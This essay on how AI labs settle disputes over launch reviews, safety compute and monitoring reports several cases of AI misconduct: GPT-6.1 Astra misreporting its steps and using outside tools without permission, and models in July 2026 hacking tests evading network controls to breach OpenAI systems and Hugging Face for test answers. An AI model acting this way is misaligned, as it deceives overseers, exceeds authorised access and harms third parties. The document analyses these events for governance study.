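Nobody has shown that either launch hurt anyone. But the safety board should have decided whether a cheaper version of a model already on sale needed a new review, even if the answer was arguably no. If the people who want to launch can also decide that a launch needs no review, the board reviews only the cases they are willing to submit.

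### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. The launch was an early trial of OpenAI's new procedure for testing whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, and the safety team had about a week to run the tests.

Pranshu Verma, Nitasha Tiku and Cat Zakrzewski of the *Washington Post* described that week in *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test* (2024). Safety staff felt pressure to hurry to meet the launch date OpenAI's leaders had set. Before the testing began, the company had invited employees to a launch party. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the paper. OpenAI answered that it hadn't cut corners, though it admitted that the launch had been stressful. A member of the team that ran the tests said the team had met its obligations, but that the company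 was rethinking how it did such work.

The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that staff had worked 20-hour days without time to double-check their results, and that an analysis after the launch found GPT-4o too persuasive by OpenAI's own standard. The system card OpenAI published in August rates the model "medium" for persuasion, and OpenAI's rules at the time allowed it to release models with that rating. So the launch probably didn't break a threshold, but OpenAI didn't publish the full case for this until three months after people had started using the model.

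A short testing period makes a danger easier to miss and harder to report. A tester who finds a problem six weeks before a launch gives engineers time to fix it. If the tester finds it two days before, the only remedy is to cancel an event that executives have already planned, which takes much stronger evidence to justify. The safety team had very little to bargain with because OpenAI had fixed the date before the talks began.

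### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In February 2025, senior safety staff at Anthropic messaged its chief executive, Dario Amodei, because they worried that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help people make biological weapons. The company was days from releasing the model, and Amodei was about to close an investment round that valued the company at more than $60 billion.

The concern came from a controlled trial. Participants had 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a version of the model without safeguards. Before the trial, Anthropic had set an average score of 80% in the second group as the sign of a dangerous model, one that would need the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. A score below 50% would suggest that several key steps were wrong. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* gives these results, along with two tests of the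 model by itself:

| Test | Result that would indicate danger | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, outside participants | 80% average | 50% (24% without the model) |
| Planning trial, Anthropic staff | 80% average | 57% (27% without the model) |
| Long virology tasks | Above 80% | 69.7% |
| Questions on biological weapons | As good as experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | Better than experts on 17 |

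No score reached the danger threshold, but the virology score fell in a middle range that Anthropic had set aside for further investigation. One employee scored 91% in the planning trial with the model's help. An average can hide such a result, which matters because an attacker needs only one good plan. However, even the best plans contained mistakes that would have made them fail in practice.

Anthropic also compared scores with and without the model, and those with it were about 2.1 times as high. The company reasoned that in the real world an improvement of up to 2.8 times would be acceptable, while five times would add significant risk, and it applied a similar standard to the trial. A fivefold improvement was impossible in the trial, because outside participants scored 24% without the model and employees scored 27%, so they would have needed 120% and 135%. An improvement of 2.8 times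 was possible, and would have meant scores of 67% for the outside participants and 76% for the employees.

Members of Anthropic's frontier red team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, were at a conference when the results arrived. They offered to work through the night and finish in 72 hours, which would have kept the release on schedule. Amodei told Bloomberg Businessweek that he refused: "If you do that, you will not do a good job." He described the delay as painful.

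A second internal team criticised the red team's report over several rounds. Then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision, as the policy required. They concluded that the model was far enough from the threshold. Anthropic released it with its ordinary safeguards, which the company was already strengthening, and warned that the next model might well need ASL-3.

Accounts differ on how long the delay lasted. Bloomberg Businessweek described "almost a week of work" and a release "a little later than expected". According to a later *TIME* profile, as retold by the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, Anthropic held the model for ten days. Both could be right if the paperwork took a few days longer than the tests.

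The system card confirms that the evidence was unusually complicated and that the teams went back and forth over it. But the boss is the source of the story about insisting on more time. A less flattering part of that story, if it is accurate, is that the safety staff's first instinct was to save the launch date. They may have expected to lose an argument over the date, or they may have wanted the launch to succeed.

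### ChatGPT's adult mode

In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults who had verified their age, starting in December. He argued that OpenAI should treat adults like adults. The company later postponed the launch to 2026.

In January 2026, OpenAI's council of outside experts on users' wellbeing unanimously objected to the plan, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. Its members feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would gain access. The *Journal* also reported that OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages had at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults.

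Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president in charge of product policy, had also criticised the feature. OpenAI dismissed her in January. The *Journal* reported that the company's stated reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague. Beiermeister called the allegation absolutely false. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised at work.

The timing is consistent with retaliation, but also with a genuine complaint about someone who happened to be a critic of the product. Neither side has published evidence that would settle which it was. The effect on other staff may be similar either way, since colleagues deciding whether to object would have seen the same sequence of events.

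The advisers had no veto, and OpenAI kept working on adult mode after they objected. In March, it put the feature on hold indefinitely. *OpenAI Ends Sora and Shelves Adult ChatGPT in Shift to Enterprise*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, links the decision to problems found in testing. But OpenAI was also dropping other consumer products to focus on business customers. It shut its video app Sora, which was reportedly losing about $1 million a day. The advisers got the outcome they wanted, perhaps partly because adult mode no longer fitted the company's plans.

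### Meta's companion chatbots

Meta lets people chat with AI characters on its social networks, and some conversations turned romantic or sexual. Most of the evidence about the company's internal debate comes from New Mexico's child safety lawsuit, in which a court made company messages public in January 2026.

Reuters reported on those filings. Early in 2024, the head of child safety policy wrote that he didn't think it was advisable or defensible to offer adults romantic AI characters who were supposed to be under 18. Safety staff also wanted parents to be able to switch the chatbots off. According to notes from that March, the AI product's managers refused and said the decision came from Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. At an earlier meeting, according to a summary, Zuckerberg had asked for a less restrictive approach in general, although he wanted to block explicit conversations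 with younger teenagers.

Meta went ahead with its chatbot characters, and minors could use them. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta rulebook that allowed the chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. In January 2026 it stopped teenagers from using the characters until it had a new version with parental controls.

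Meta accuses New Mexico of picking documents that suit the state's case, and cites Zuckerberg's limits on explicit content as proof that he took the danger seriously. Some caution is reasonable, because the state's lawyers chose the messages and the notes about parental controls record what one group of employees had heard about Zuckerberg's wishes. Still, Meta adopted a version of the parental controls two years after its safety staff asked for them.

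### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, in October 2026, about a month after GPT-6 Astra. The company cancelled the release in late September.

Internal tests had found that the model was less honest than its predecessor about which steps it had taken to complete a task. They also found that it went beyond what users had authorised, for example by using outside tools and services without asking for permission, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

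Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, explained the decision as a trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness". A lazy model takes a shortcut or gives up when it meets an obstacle. Suppose a user asks a model to update a sales report, but the file needs a password. A lazy model stops or makes up plausible figures, while a persistent one looks for another way in and may find a colleague's password in an old message. Training that rewards finishing the job encourages persistence, unless the training also penalises going too far.

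GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy, but it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and reporting its work, Jain said in a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. The improvement a capability team would have wanted may have come from the same change that produced the safety finding. If so, both teams were trying to find the right point on one scale, rather than one team simply objecting to the other's work.

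It isn't clear who wanted to launch and who wanted to wait. Jain spoke for the company, and the reports don't name anyone who disagreed. They also don't show who made the final decision or whether the directors' Safety and Security Committee took part. The reason for waiting was deception and overstepping, which are faults in how a model behaves, while most of the thresholds in OpenAI's framework concern what a model can do. After its sycophantic update of 2025, OpenAI had promised to consider blocking launches over deception, and this looks like a case of the company doing so.

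The cancellation was a smaller setback for OpenAI than it sounds. The company kept the underlying model for later versions, and Jain said it would look for the cause of the problems and use training that rewards the right behaviour. GPT-6 Astra was still on sale. The deployment team also had something new to offer customers, because OpenAI almost immediately launched a different model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which it advertised in *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* as nearly matching GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price.

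Sol's results make it harder to tell what safety standard OpenAI applied. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* reports that Sol failed 4.3% of the time on one stress test of safety when operating a computer, and tried to get around warnings in 23.5% of cases on another. Both rates were much lower than GPT-6 Sol's (17.4% and 64.4%) but higher than GPT-6 Astra's (2.4% and 17.4%). OpenAI may have compared each model with its own predecessor, so that Sol passed because it had improved and GPT-6.1 Astra failed because it had got worse. Or GPT-6.1 Astra may have done worse than Sol in absolute terms. The reports of the cancellation give no scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, so an outsider can't tell which explanation is right.

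Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out nearly two months later, a few days before Anthropic's stock market debut. It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, according to the system card passages in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. That sounds close to one of the faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1. Leaving out an obstacle may be less serious than giving a false account of what one did, and OpenAI could reasonably treat the two differently, but it hasn't shown where it draws the line.

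Public pressure was intense that week. OpenAI was apologising for its agents' intrusion into Australian government websites. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop it from developing new products without safety standards approved by a third party, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026). Earlier that month, Altman had joined calls for slower AI development, as Rai (2026) notes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. OpenAI would have found it very hard to defend releasing a model that its own testers considered more deceptive. This case can't show whether it would also have held the model back under less public pressure.

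### What the delayed launches have in common

The table puts the eight cases in order of date. "Substitute" means another new product that the company could launch instead.

| Case | When did the concern arise? | Worrying measurement? | Substitute? | Public attention to the danger? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | No review beforehand | No | No | No | Test went ahead |
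| Bard, 2023 | Shortly before launch | No | No | Some | Launched as an experiment |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Review reportedly skipped | No | No | No | Launched |
| Meta's companions, 2024 | During planning | No | No | Little | Went ahead; teenagers lost access in 2026 |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Tests squeezed into a week | None known before launch | No | Little | Launched on the planned date |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | Days before launch | Yes | No | No | Delayed by up to ten days |
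| Adult mode, 2026 | Months before launch | Yes | No | Yes | Delayed, then shelved |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Before the planned October launch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Cancelled; successor about two months later |

In these cases, how early staff raised a concern doesn't explain whether the launch was delayed. Meta's safety staff objected while the company was still planning its product, and were overruled. Anthropic's staff raised the alarm a few days before a release and got more time than they had asked for. Finding a problem early should still help, because it is easier to fix then, but when a fix works there is usually no dispute to report.

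Public attention also has a mixed record. Adult mode and GPT-6.1 Astra both drew public attention, and Meta changed its rules only after reporters and a court exposed them. But nobody outside Anthropic and its consultants knew about the worry over Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Attention can also speed up a launch. Google launched Bard quickly because so many people were talking about ChatGPT.

Whether substitutes matter depends on what counts as one. GPT-6.1 Astra is the only case where the company had another new product ready. If an older model still on sale also counts, then GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all had substitutes, and two of those three launched on time. A substitute probably makes a long delay easier to accept, but these cases provide little evidence for that.

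The remaining explanation, measurement, fits all eight products. The three with a worrying test result were delayed, and the other five weren't. This may be because executives can show a number to investors and customers, and because a number is harder to dismiss as one employee's temperament. The sycophantic GPT-4o update also fits, since OpenAI launched it when its scores were good and testers had only a vague unease about it.

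### Why eight cases can't establish a cause

The pattern looks stronger than it is. If measurement had nothing to do with delay, the three cases with a worrying measurement would exactly match the three delays only once in 56 tries. That might be impressive if someone had predicted the match in advance, but the comparison above tested four features on cases whose outcomes were already known, and the definitions were flexible. For instance, someone could argue that Claude 3.7 Sonnet doesn't belong in the "yes" column because it never crossed Anthropic's danger threshold.

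The date of each decision explains the eight outcomes equally well. All five decisions to launch came between 2022 and 2024, and all three delays came in 2025 or 2026. During those years labs adopted safety frameworks, models became more dangerous and governments started to pay attention, so any of these changes could have caused the delays. The sycophancy case counts against the date as a full explanation, since OpenAI launched that update in April 2025, but one extra case gives little reason to prefer measurement as the explanation.

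Cause and effect may also run the other way. When a launch skips review, as GPT-4's test in India did, there is no measurement that could raise concern. An executive already inclined to wait will order more tests, as Amodei did. Excluding the India and Turbo cases leaves six and raises the chance of a perfect match to one in 20.

The most serious problem is that delays granted quietly rarely become public. Suppose safety staff at labs have a worrying measurement in 100 disputes and only a hunch in another 100, and half of each group end in a delay. Measurement then makes no difference. Suppose also that the public hears about 2% of the delays that follow a hunch, because the lab has no test result to publish, and 10% of all the other disputes. The known cases would include five delays and five launches with a measurement, but one delay and five launches with a hunch. Measurement would seem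 to raise the chance of delay from 17% to 50%, only because the public hears about fewer of the delays that follow a hunch.

The eight known disputes leave out some cases, including the two delays that Zico Kolter's committee formally requested at OpenAI. Five of the eight involve OpenAI's models or products, so the set is better evidence about that company than about labs in general.

A better test would need a complete record of each lab's requests for more time before a launch, including the evidence behind each request and the answer it received. An auditor could then compare requests that included a measurement with those that didn't, within the same company and year. The records of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group might supply part of this information.

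## How are compute, staff and time divided?

A safety team has to ask for people and compute as well as time before a launch. Disputes over these resources are the most distributive of the teams' three kinds of dispute, because a chip running one team's job can't run another's at the same time. Better evidence can end a disagreement about a test, and teams can settle a dispute about a release by trading one part of it for another.

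Renting more chips rarely settles a dispute over compute, because every team can find a use for them. These uses also produce results at different speeds. Serving customers brings in money the same day, and training may produce a better model within months. Safety research may take years to show results, or may prevent an accident without anyone knowing. An executive comparing the three can easily give safety whatever is left over without deciding that it matters less.

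### The 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI tried to protect one kind of safety research from this competition. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, that would work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

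Ten months later both leaders left and OpenAI disbanded the team. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that, according to about six people familiar with the team's work, it never received close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more between budget meetings, but the sources said executives routinely rejected the team's requests. Leike wrote as he left that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

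Whether OpenAI broke the pledge depends on how one reads it. If the company had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, it promised 20 units to the problem over four years. Spread evenly, that is 5 units a year, or a little over 4 in the team's ten months. If OpenAI used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use every year, it would use 1,500 units over the four years, and the promised 20 would be 1.3% of the total.

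One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team whether to expect equal yearly shares of the compute or 1–2% in each of the first three years and the rest in the fourth. The second plan would let OpenAI give the work very little until 2027 and still be on schedule.

So "nothing close to 20%" doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, since about 4% would have been on schedule. The rejected requests are stronger evidence. OpenAI had called the team its "chief basic research bet", and if it meant to provide the compute, it had little reason to keep turning the team down. But executives refused other researchers too. A later report, *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*, describes researchers outside language models who were often denied compute or got too little to test their ideas. The executives may simply have favoured whatever improved the main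 product.

In 2024 five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said it would, but he described the 20% as going to safety-related research in general, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. Sam Altman posted that it was for "safety efforts across the entire company", according to NDTV. OpenAI's original announcement partly supports them, because the company said it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI reserved the compute for controlling superintelligent systems and described work on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT as additional. Under Kwon and Altman's broader wording, a filter on ChatGPT could count towards the 20%.

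There was no agreed way to measure the pledge, so the team depended on a powerful advocate. Kahn's sources thought Sutskever was the only member with enough influence, and he stopped working at OpenAI after voting to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Five of them said compute became harder to get after that, while another said the problem had existed from the start. Either way, the team had to bargain for compute again every quarter, and it got nothing extra if bargaining failed.

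### The price of monitoring

In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, largely to find answers to the tests.

OpenAI's new monitoring rule, announced a month later, starts with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when they use tools in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or in tests. It covers all tool use by Astra. The overhead of roughly 20% applies to inference (running a model, not adjusting it during training) and varies a lot between tasks, according to OpenAI.

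Unlike the 20% of 2023, this 20% is relative to the compute used for monitored inference. If that inference makes up 30% of a lab's compute, monitoring adds only 6% to the lab's total. OpenAI hasn't revealed what the share is in practice, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, but a spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost on to customers.

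### Why OpenAI paid after the accident

OpenAI already monitored many of its large training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents, but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that these monitors did not run on the July tests that went wrong. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. There is no public evidence that anyone asked to monitor those tests and was turned down. The superalignment team had asked for compute for research, not for monitoring. The incident therefore only partly supports the conclusion that OpenAI withheld resources from safety until something went wrong.

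One change was in the company's estimate of the danger. Suppose monitoring costs $10 million a year and would reliably prevent an accident costing $200 million. It is worth buying if the yearly chance of an accident is above 5%. A company that puts the chance at 1% will decline, while one that has just had an accident will probably buy it. OpenAI's chief scientist said the company had underestimated the model, but some of the evidence was available earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know about the message board or understand its significance.

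The benefit was also easier to demonstrate. OpenAI could run its monitors on records of the incident and check what they would have caught. The superalignment team couldn't run a comparable test because it was preparing for systems that didn't exist yet.

The most important difference may be what happens when people can't agree. Under quarterly budgets, a safety team that failed to persuade the executives got no extra compute, whereas the new rule stops a capability team from starting its training run until it has arranged monitoring. Capability researchers therefore have a reason to find the compute themselves, and the safety team doesn't need an advocate as influential as Sutskever at the budget meeting.

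Lost research time probably doesn't explain the change by itself. If a team spends all its compute on inference that OpenAI now monitors, a 20% overhead with no extra chips cuts its output to about 83% (100/120), a loss of nearly nine weeks of work a year. The pause in reinforcement learning after the incident lasted two weeks. A team that cared only about speed might prefer one such incident a year to permanent monitoring. This comparison overstates the time lost to monitoring, because OpenAI monitors only part of its work, and understates the time lost to the incident, because the largest training run waited longer and staff had to move to security work.

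But much of the harm from an accident falls on people outside the team. Hugging Face had to deal with intruders on its servers, and a more capable model could do far worse. Executives also have to answer to governments. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about the incident in late August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI had already announced the monitoring by then, but it could have expected some government response. The discovery that Astra might have Critical cyber abilities was a separate reason to spend more on monitoring, so we can't tell how much the accident alone changed.

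### Disbanded and merged teams

OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised its safety staff. Most of the table comes from The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, and the last row comes from the disputed report about the Preparedness team.

| Team | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | May 2024 | Disbanded; about 25 people moved to other teams |
| AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Disbanded when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned |
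| Mission Alignment | February 2026 | Disbanded after 16 months; seven people moved to other teams |
| Safety department | July 2026 | Moved under Mia Glaese, who also oversees research |
| Preparedness | July 2026 | Reportedly disbanded; OpenAI denies it |

According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, OpenAI created the team to promote the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. The Next Web calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment, but the two teams had different jobs. Disbanding Mission Alignment may have mattered for OpenAI's culture, but it is weak evidence of how much technical safety research the company does.

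The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given the subjects covered by its Preparedness team, such as biology and cybersecurity, to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI replied that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web noted in an update to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) that nobody disputes the division of work by subject. It also admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

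The original article raised the concern that no single team now has an overall view of the risks. OpenAI's reply partly addresses this, because Jain should have that view. But she also runs the rest of safety, so she may give catastrophic risk less attention than someone with no other job would.

Disbanding a team doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of safety work, since the same people may continue it elsewhere. But it removes a budget that outsiders can ask about and a leader who will complain if the budget shrinks. Some people also leave. Fortune (2024) named eight researchers, including co-founder John Schulman, who left after Sutskever and Leike.

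### Inside research or separate from it?

Mark Chen argued for moving safety under Glaese partly because it would give safety staff an earlier say. He also thought the work had become harder to coordinate. "We are training models at a much faster cadence," he wrote, according to Gizmodo, and the time between releases had also fallen.

Suppose 40 testers have 12 weeks between models, or 480 person-weeks of work. If the gap falls to six weeks, they have 240. Hiring 40 more people restores the total, but an eight-week experiment still won't fit in the gap. Testers who sit with the researchers can start before the model is finished.

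Critics quoted by The Next Web reply that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product. The head of research wants models to improve quickly, and now also decides how much compute the safety team gets. The same argument arose in 2024, when OpenAI moved the superalignment researchers into its wider research division. Holmes wrote in The Information that the move appeared to give Altman more direct power.

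OpenAI's history partly supports both sides. The people who needed to see the warning signs in May did not receive them, which is an argument for closer contact between teams. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra about two months after the merger, so a safety department under research leadership can evidently help stop a launch, at least when the public is watching. But a separate team gains little from its place on the organisation chart if it has no separate budget. The superalignment team had its own name, famous leaders and a public pledge, and it still had to ask the same executives for chips.

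A lab can use different arrangements for different teams. People who design safeguards need to work closely with researchers so that they can change the model while it is still easy to do so. People who judge whether those safeguards are good enough can report to someone else and have compute that the head of research can't take away. Anthropic's Alignment Stress Testing team does similar reviews. Separating the reviewers duplicates some work and means they hear about problems later than their colleagues do.

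### How much do labs spend on safety?

Outsiders can't easily compare labs because Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI don't appear to publish what share of their compute or staff time goes to safety.

The isolated figures available are a poor guide to how labs divide their resources. OpenAI says it has committed a $7.5 million grant to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK's AI Security Institute. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue in August at about $40 billion, so the grant equals less than two hours' revenue. But most of OpenAI's safety spending is presumably internal, and the grant doesn't indicate how large that spending is.

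Better figures would also require a definition of safety work. If the new monitoring counts, OpenAI's safety spending rose sharply in August 2026, even if researchers studying how to control future systems got no more compute. Headcounts have the same problem, because an engineer who makes a model resist hidden instructions improves both its safety and the product.

### Making the division less painful

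Some changes help both sides, including several that followed the Hugging Face incident. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. Agents that couldn't solve a task kept spending compute on it and tried riskier methods. OpenAI is now training models to report a broken task or stop safely, which should save compute and reduce the danger. Deleting the unsolved tasks would be worse, because some may be solvable but very hard, and solving one would reveal a new ability.

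Teams can also share tools. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it puts around ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during this test. It had already built these for customers, so using them in research should take relatively few extra resources. They don't suit every test, because testers sometimes need to see what a model can do with weaker safeguards.

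Monitoring can be made to use less compute. OpenAI's system first runs simple detectors on everything and sends suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more compute. Suppose the detectors use 5% as much compute as the activity they monitor, and a full investigation uses as much as the activity it investigates. If the detectors send 15% of activity to the investigators, the total overhead is 20%. If better detectors send only 5%, the overhead falls to 10%, and the capability team can use the compute saved. This gives capability researchers a reason to help improve the detectors, provided that someone checks that the detectors aren't missing more suspicious activity.

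Limited use inside the company can also help both safety teams and researchers. OpenAI describes a model, built to work alone for very long periods, that behaved in unwanted ways existing tests hadn't caught. The company paused access, turned the problems into new tests, improved the model and its safeguards, then let staff use it again under monitoring.

A lab can also agree in advance to give safety more resources as its models become more capable. OpenAI's monitoring rule does this by starting at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol and covering more of Astra's activity. The compute used for monitoring also grows with the amount of research. In the earlier example, the 2023 pledge provided 5 units a year however large OpenAI became. If a 20% overhead applied to half the company's compute, monitoring would receive 10 units in the first year and 80 in the fourth. Such a rule is easier to accept early,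 before anyone knows whose project will have to give up compute.

None of this helps much with research that has no product benefit and can't be justified by a past accident, which includes most of what the superalignment team wanted to do. Someone still has to take chips away from another use to run it. A lab that wants to promise compute for such research could avoid the confusion of 2023 by stating a minimum for each year, defining which projects count, and letting someone outside the research division check the total.

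## How do incentives shape what each team reports and demands?

A team that asks for compute or another week of testing usually knows more about its own work than the executive who decides. What the team reports, and how much it asks for, depends partly on what its members stand to gain or lose. They may have targets to meet, want a promotion, or care about the outcome. Economists have studied this problem in companies, and four of their models help explain disputes in AI labs, though none is about AI.

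### Rewarding what is easy to measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs with several duties, only some of which an employer can measure. One example is a teacher whose pay depends on students' test scores. The teacher has a reason to spend more time on tested skills and less on curiosity or creative thinking. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina went further and gave her students the answers to the test.

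A bonus makes people work harder, but it also redirects their attention. Suppose an engineer at a lab happily works 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how she divides the time. Her manager asks her to spend 30 hours building features and 10 hours looking for ways the product could hurt people, and she agrees. Then the company introduces a bonus for each feature but none for the checks, because nobody can count the accidents she prevents. Every hour of checking now costs her money, so she stops checking. If the checks were worth more than the extra features, the company would do better to drop the bonus, even though it can measure features perfectly.

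An employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by reducing the rewards for competing tasks. When the task is hard to measure, the employer may have to use the second method.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that employers should put easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and hard-to-measure tasks in another. This is an argument for having a separate safety team on fixed pay and a deployment team with targets for users and revenue. But separation turns a conflict within one engineer's job into a conflict between two teams, and gives the deployment team a strong incentive to launch. It also works badly if the person who builds a feature is the most likely to notice its flaws.

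Safety staff can respond to targets in the same way. If a lab counts completed tests, its testers have a reason to run many routine tests and ignore a vague worry, like the one some testers had about the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

### Why reports get vague

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed person who reports to a decision-maker. If the two want different things, the report gives only a rough range, which widens as their preferences diverge.

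Suppose the launch delay a chief executive would choose if she knew everything the testers know is equally likely to be any length from 0 to 60 days. The testers know this length, but they always want 6 days more. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the actual delay and the one it wants. If she believed whatever number the testers reported, they would add 6 days. She would learn to subtract 6, they would add 12, and soon the exact numbers would be uninformative.

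A cruder report can still work. The testers say either "short" or "long", and the chief executive responds with a delay of 9 or 39 days. If her ideal delay is 18 days, the testers want 24, halfway between 9 and 39, so they don't mind which word they use. They prefer to say "short" if her ideal is below 18 days and "long" if it is above. Her responses also make sense, because 9 and 39 are the midpoints of the ranges 0 to 18 and 18 to 60.

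If the testers wanted only 2 extra days, their reports could credibly distinguish up to four ranges. If they wanted 15 or more, she would learn nothing from them. Before the testers know what the tests will show, both they and she would do better on average with more detailed reports.

Deployment managers have the same problem. If they warn that every delay will lose an important customer, the chief executive can't tell which warnings are true.

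Vague reports aren't always strategic, since testers may be unsure. The model also assumes that nobody can check the report. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this model with ones in which people can withhold evidence but can't falsify it. A chief executive who can read the test results herself doesn't have to guess how much the testers have exaggerated. If she knows a test took place but nobody shows her the result, she can assume it was inconvenient. But she still has to rely on the testers' judgement about what the results mean and how long a fix would take.

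She could also get more detailed reports by appointing a head of safety who agrees with her about most things, but that person may not look very hard for reasons to object.

### Two advocates or one neutral team

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) compares a single neutral investigator with two who argue opposite sides, as lawyers do in a trial. It assumes that an organisation can't see how hard people look for evidence, so the organisation can reward them only according to its final decision.

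Suppose a lab plans to release a model to selected customers. It would hold the model back if it got good evidence of danger, and release it to everyone if it got good evidence that the safeguards work. If it gets both kinds of evidence, or neither, it keeps to the plan. Looking for either kind takes effort worth $1,000 and succeeds 40% of the time.

If one neutral team does both searches, the lab can pay it a bonus whenever the plan changes. The plan changes 40% of the time with one search and only 48% with both (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), because it stays the same if both searches find something. The second search adds 8 percentage points, so the bonus must be $12,500 to make that search worth the effort. On average, the lab pays $6,000 for $2,000 worth of work.

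Now suppose the lab gives the searches to two teams and pays each only when the decision favors it. A team that doesn't look for evidence never wins, and one that does wins 24% of the time (0.4 × 0.6). A bonus of about $4,170 is enough to get each team to look, and the lab pays about $2,000 in total on average.

The neutral team also has a reason to hide evidence. If it finds both kinds and reports both, it gets nothing, but if it reports only one kind, it gets $12,500. Advocates hide inconvenient evidence too, but each has an opponent looking for it.

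The bonus in this example could be anything people gain from changing a decision, such as a better reputation. It matters more that the two sides have similar resources. If the safety team has so little time that its chance of finding a danger falls to 20%, the lab will hold the model back 12% of the time (0.2 × 0.6) and release it to everyone 32% of the time (0.4 × 0.8). With equal resources, each would happen 24% of the time. The model is just as dangerous as before, but the lab is now more likely to release it to everyone than to hold it back. This is a reason to worry about cases like GPT-4o, whose testers had about a week.

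Advocates also need evidence that others can check. Their interests are far apart, so on Crawford and Sobel's reasoning an executive should give little weight to their unsupported claims. Anthropic's two-team review of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a little like using opposing advocates, although both teams did safety work and neither was assigned to argue for release.

### When people have to carry out decisions they dislike

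*Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) models a decision-maker who chooses a project and a possibly less informed implementer who carries it out. If both prefer the same kind of project, the decision-maker can ignore evidence against it and still count on the implementer to work hard. If their preferences differ, the decision-maker has more reason to choose what the evidence supports, so the implementer can treat the choice as a sign that the evidence favors the project.

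For example, an executive who wants to launch early needs engineers to build the safeguards. If they are as keen to launch as she is, she can give the order whatever the tests show. But if they are sceptical and will work half-heartedly on a launch they think is premature, she has to consider whether the tests would convince them. However, sceptical engineers are also less motivated when she is right to launch.

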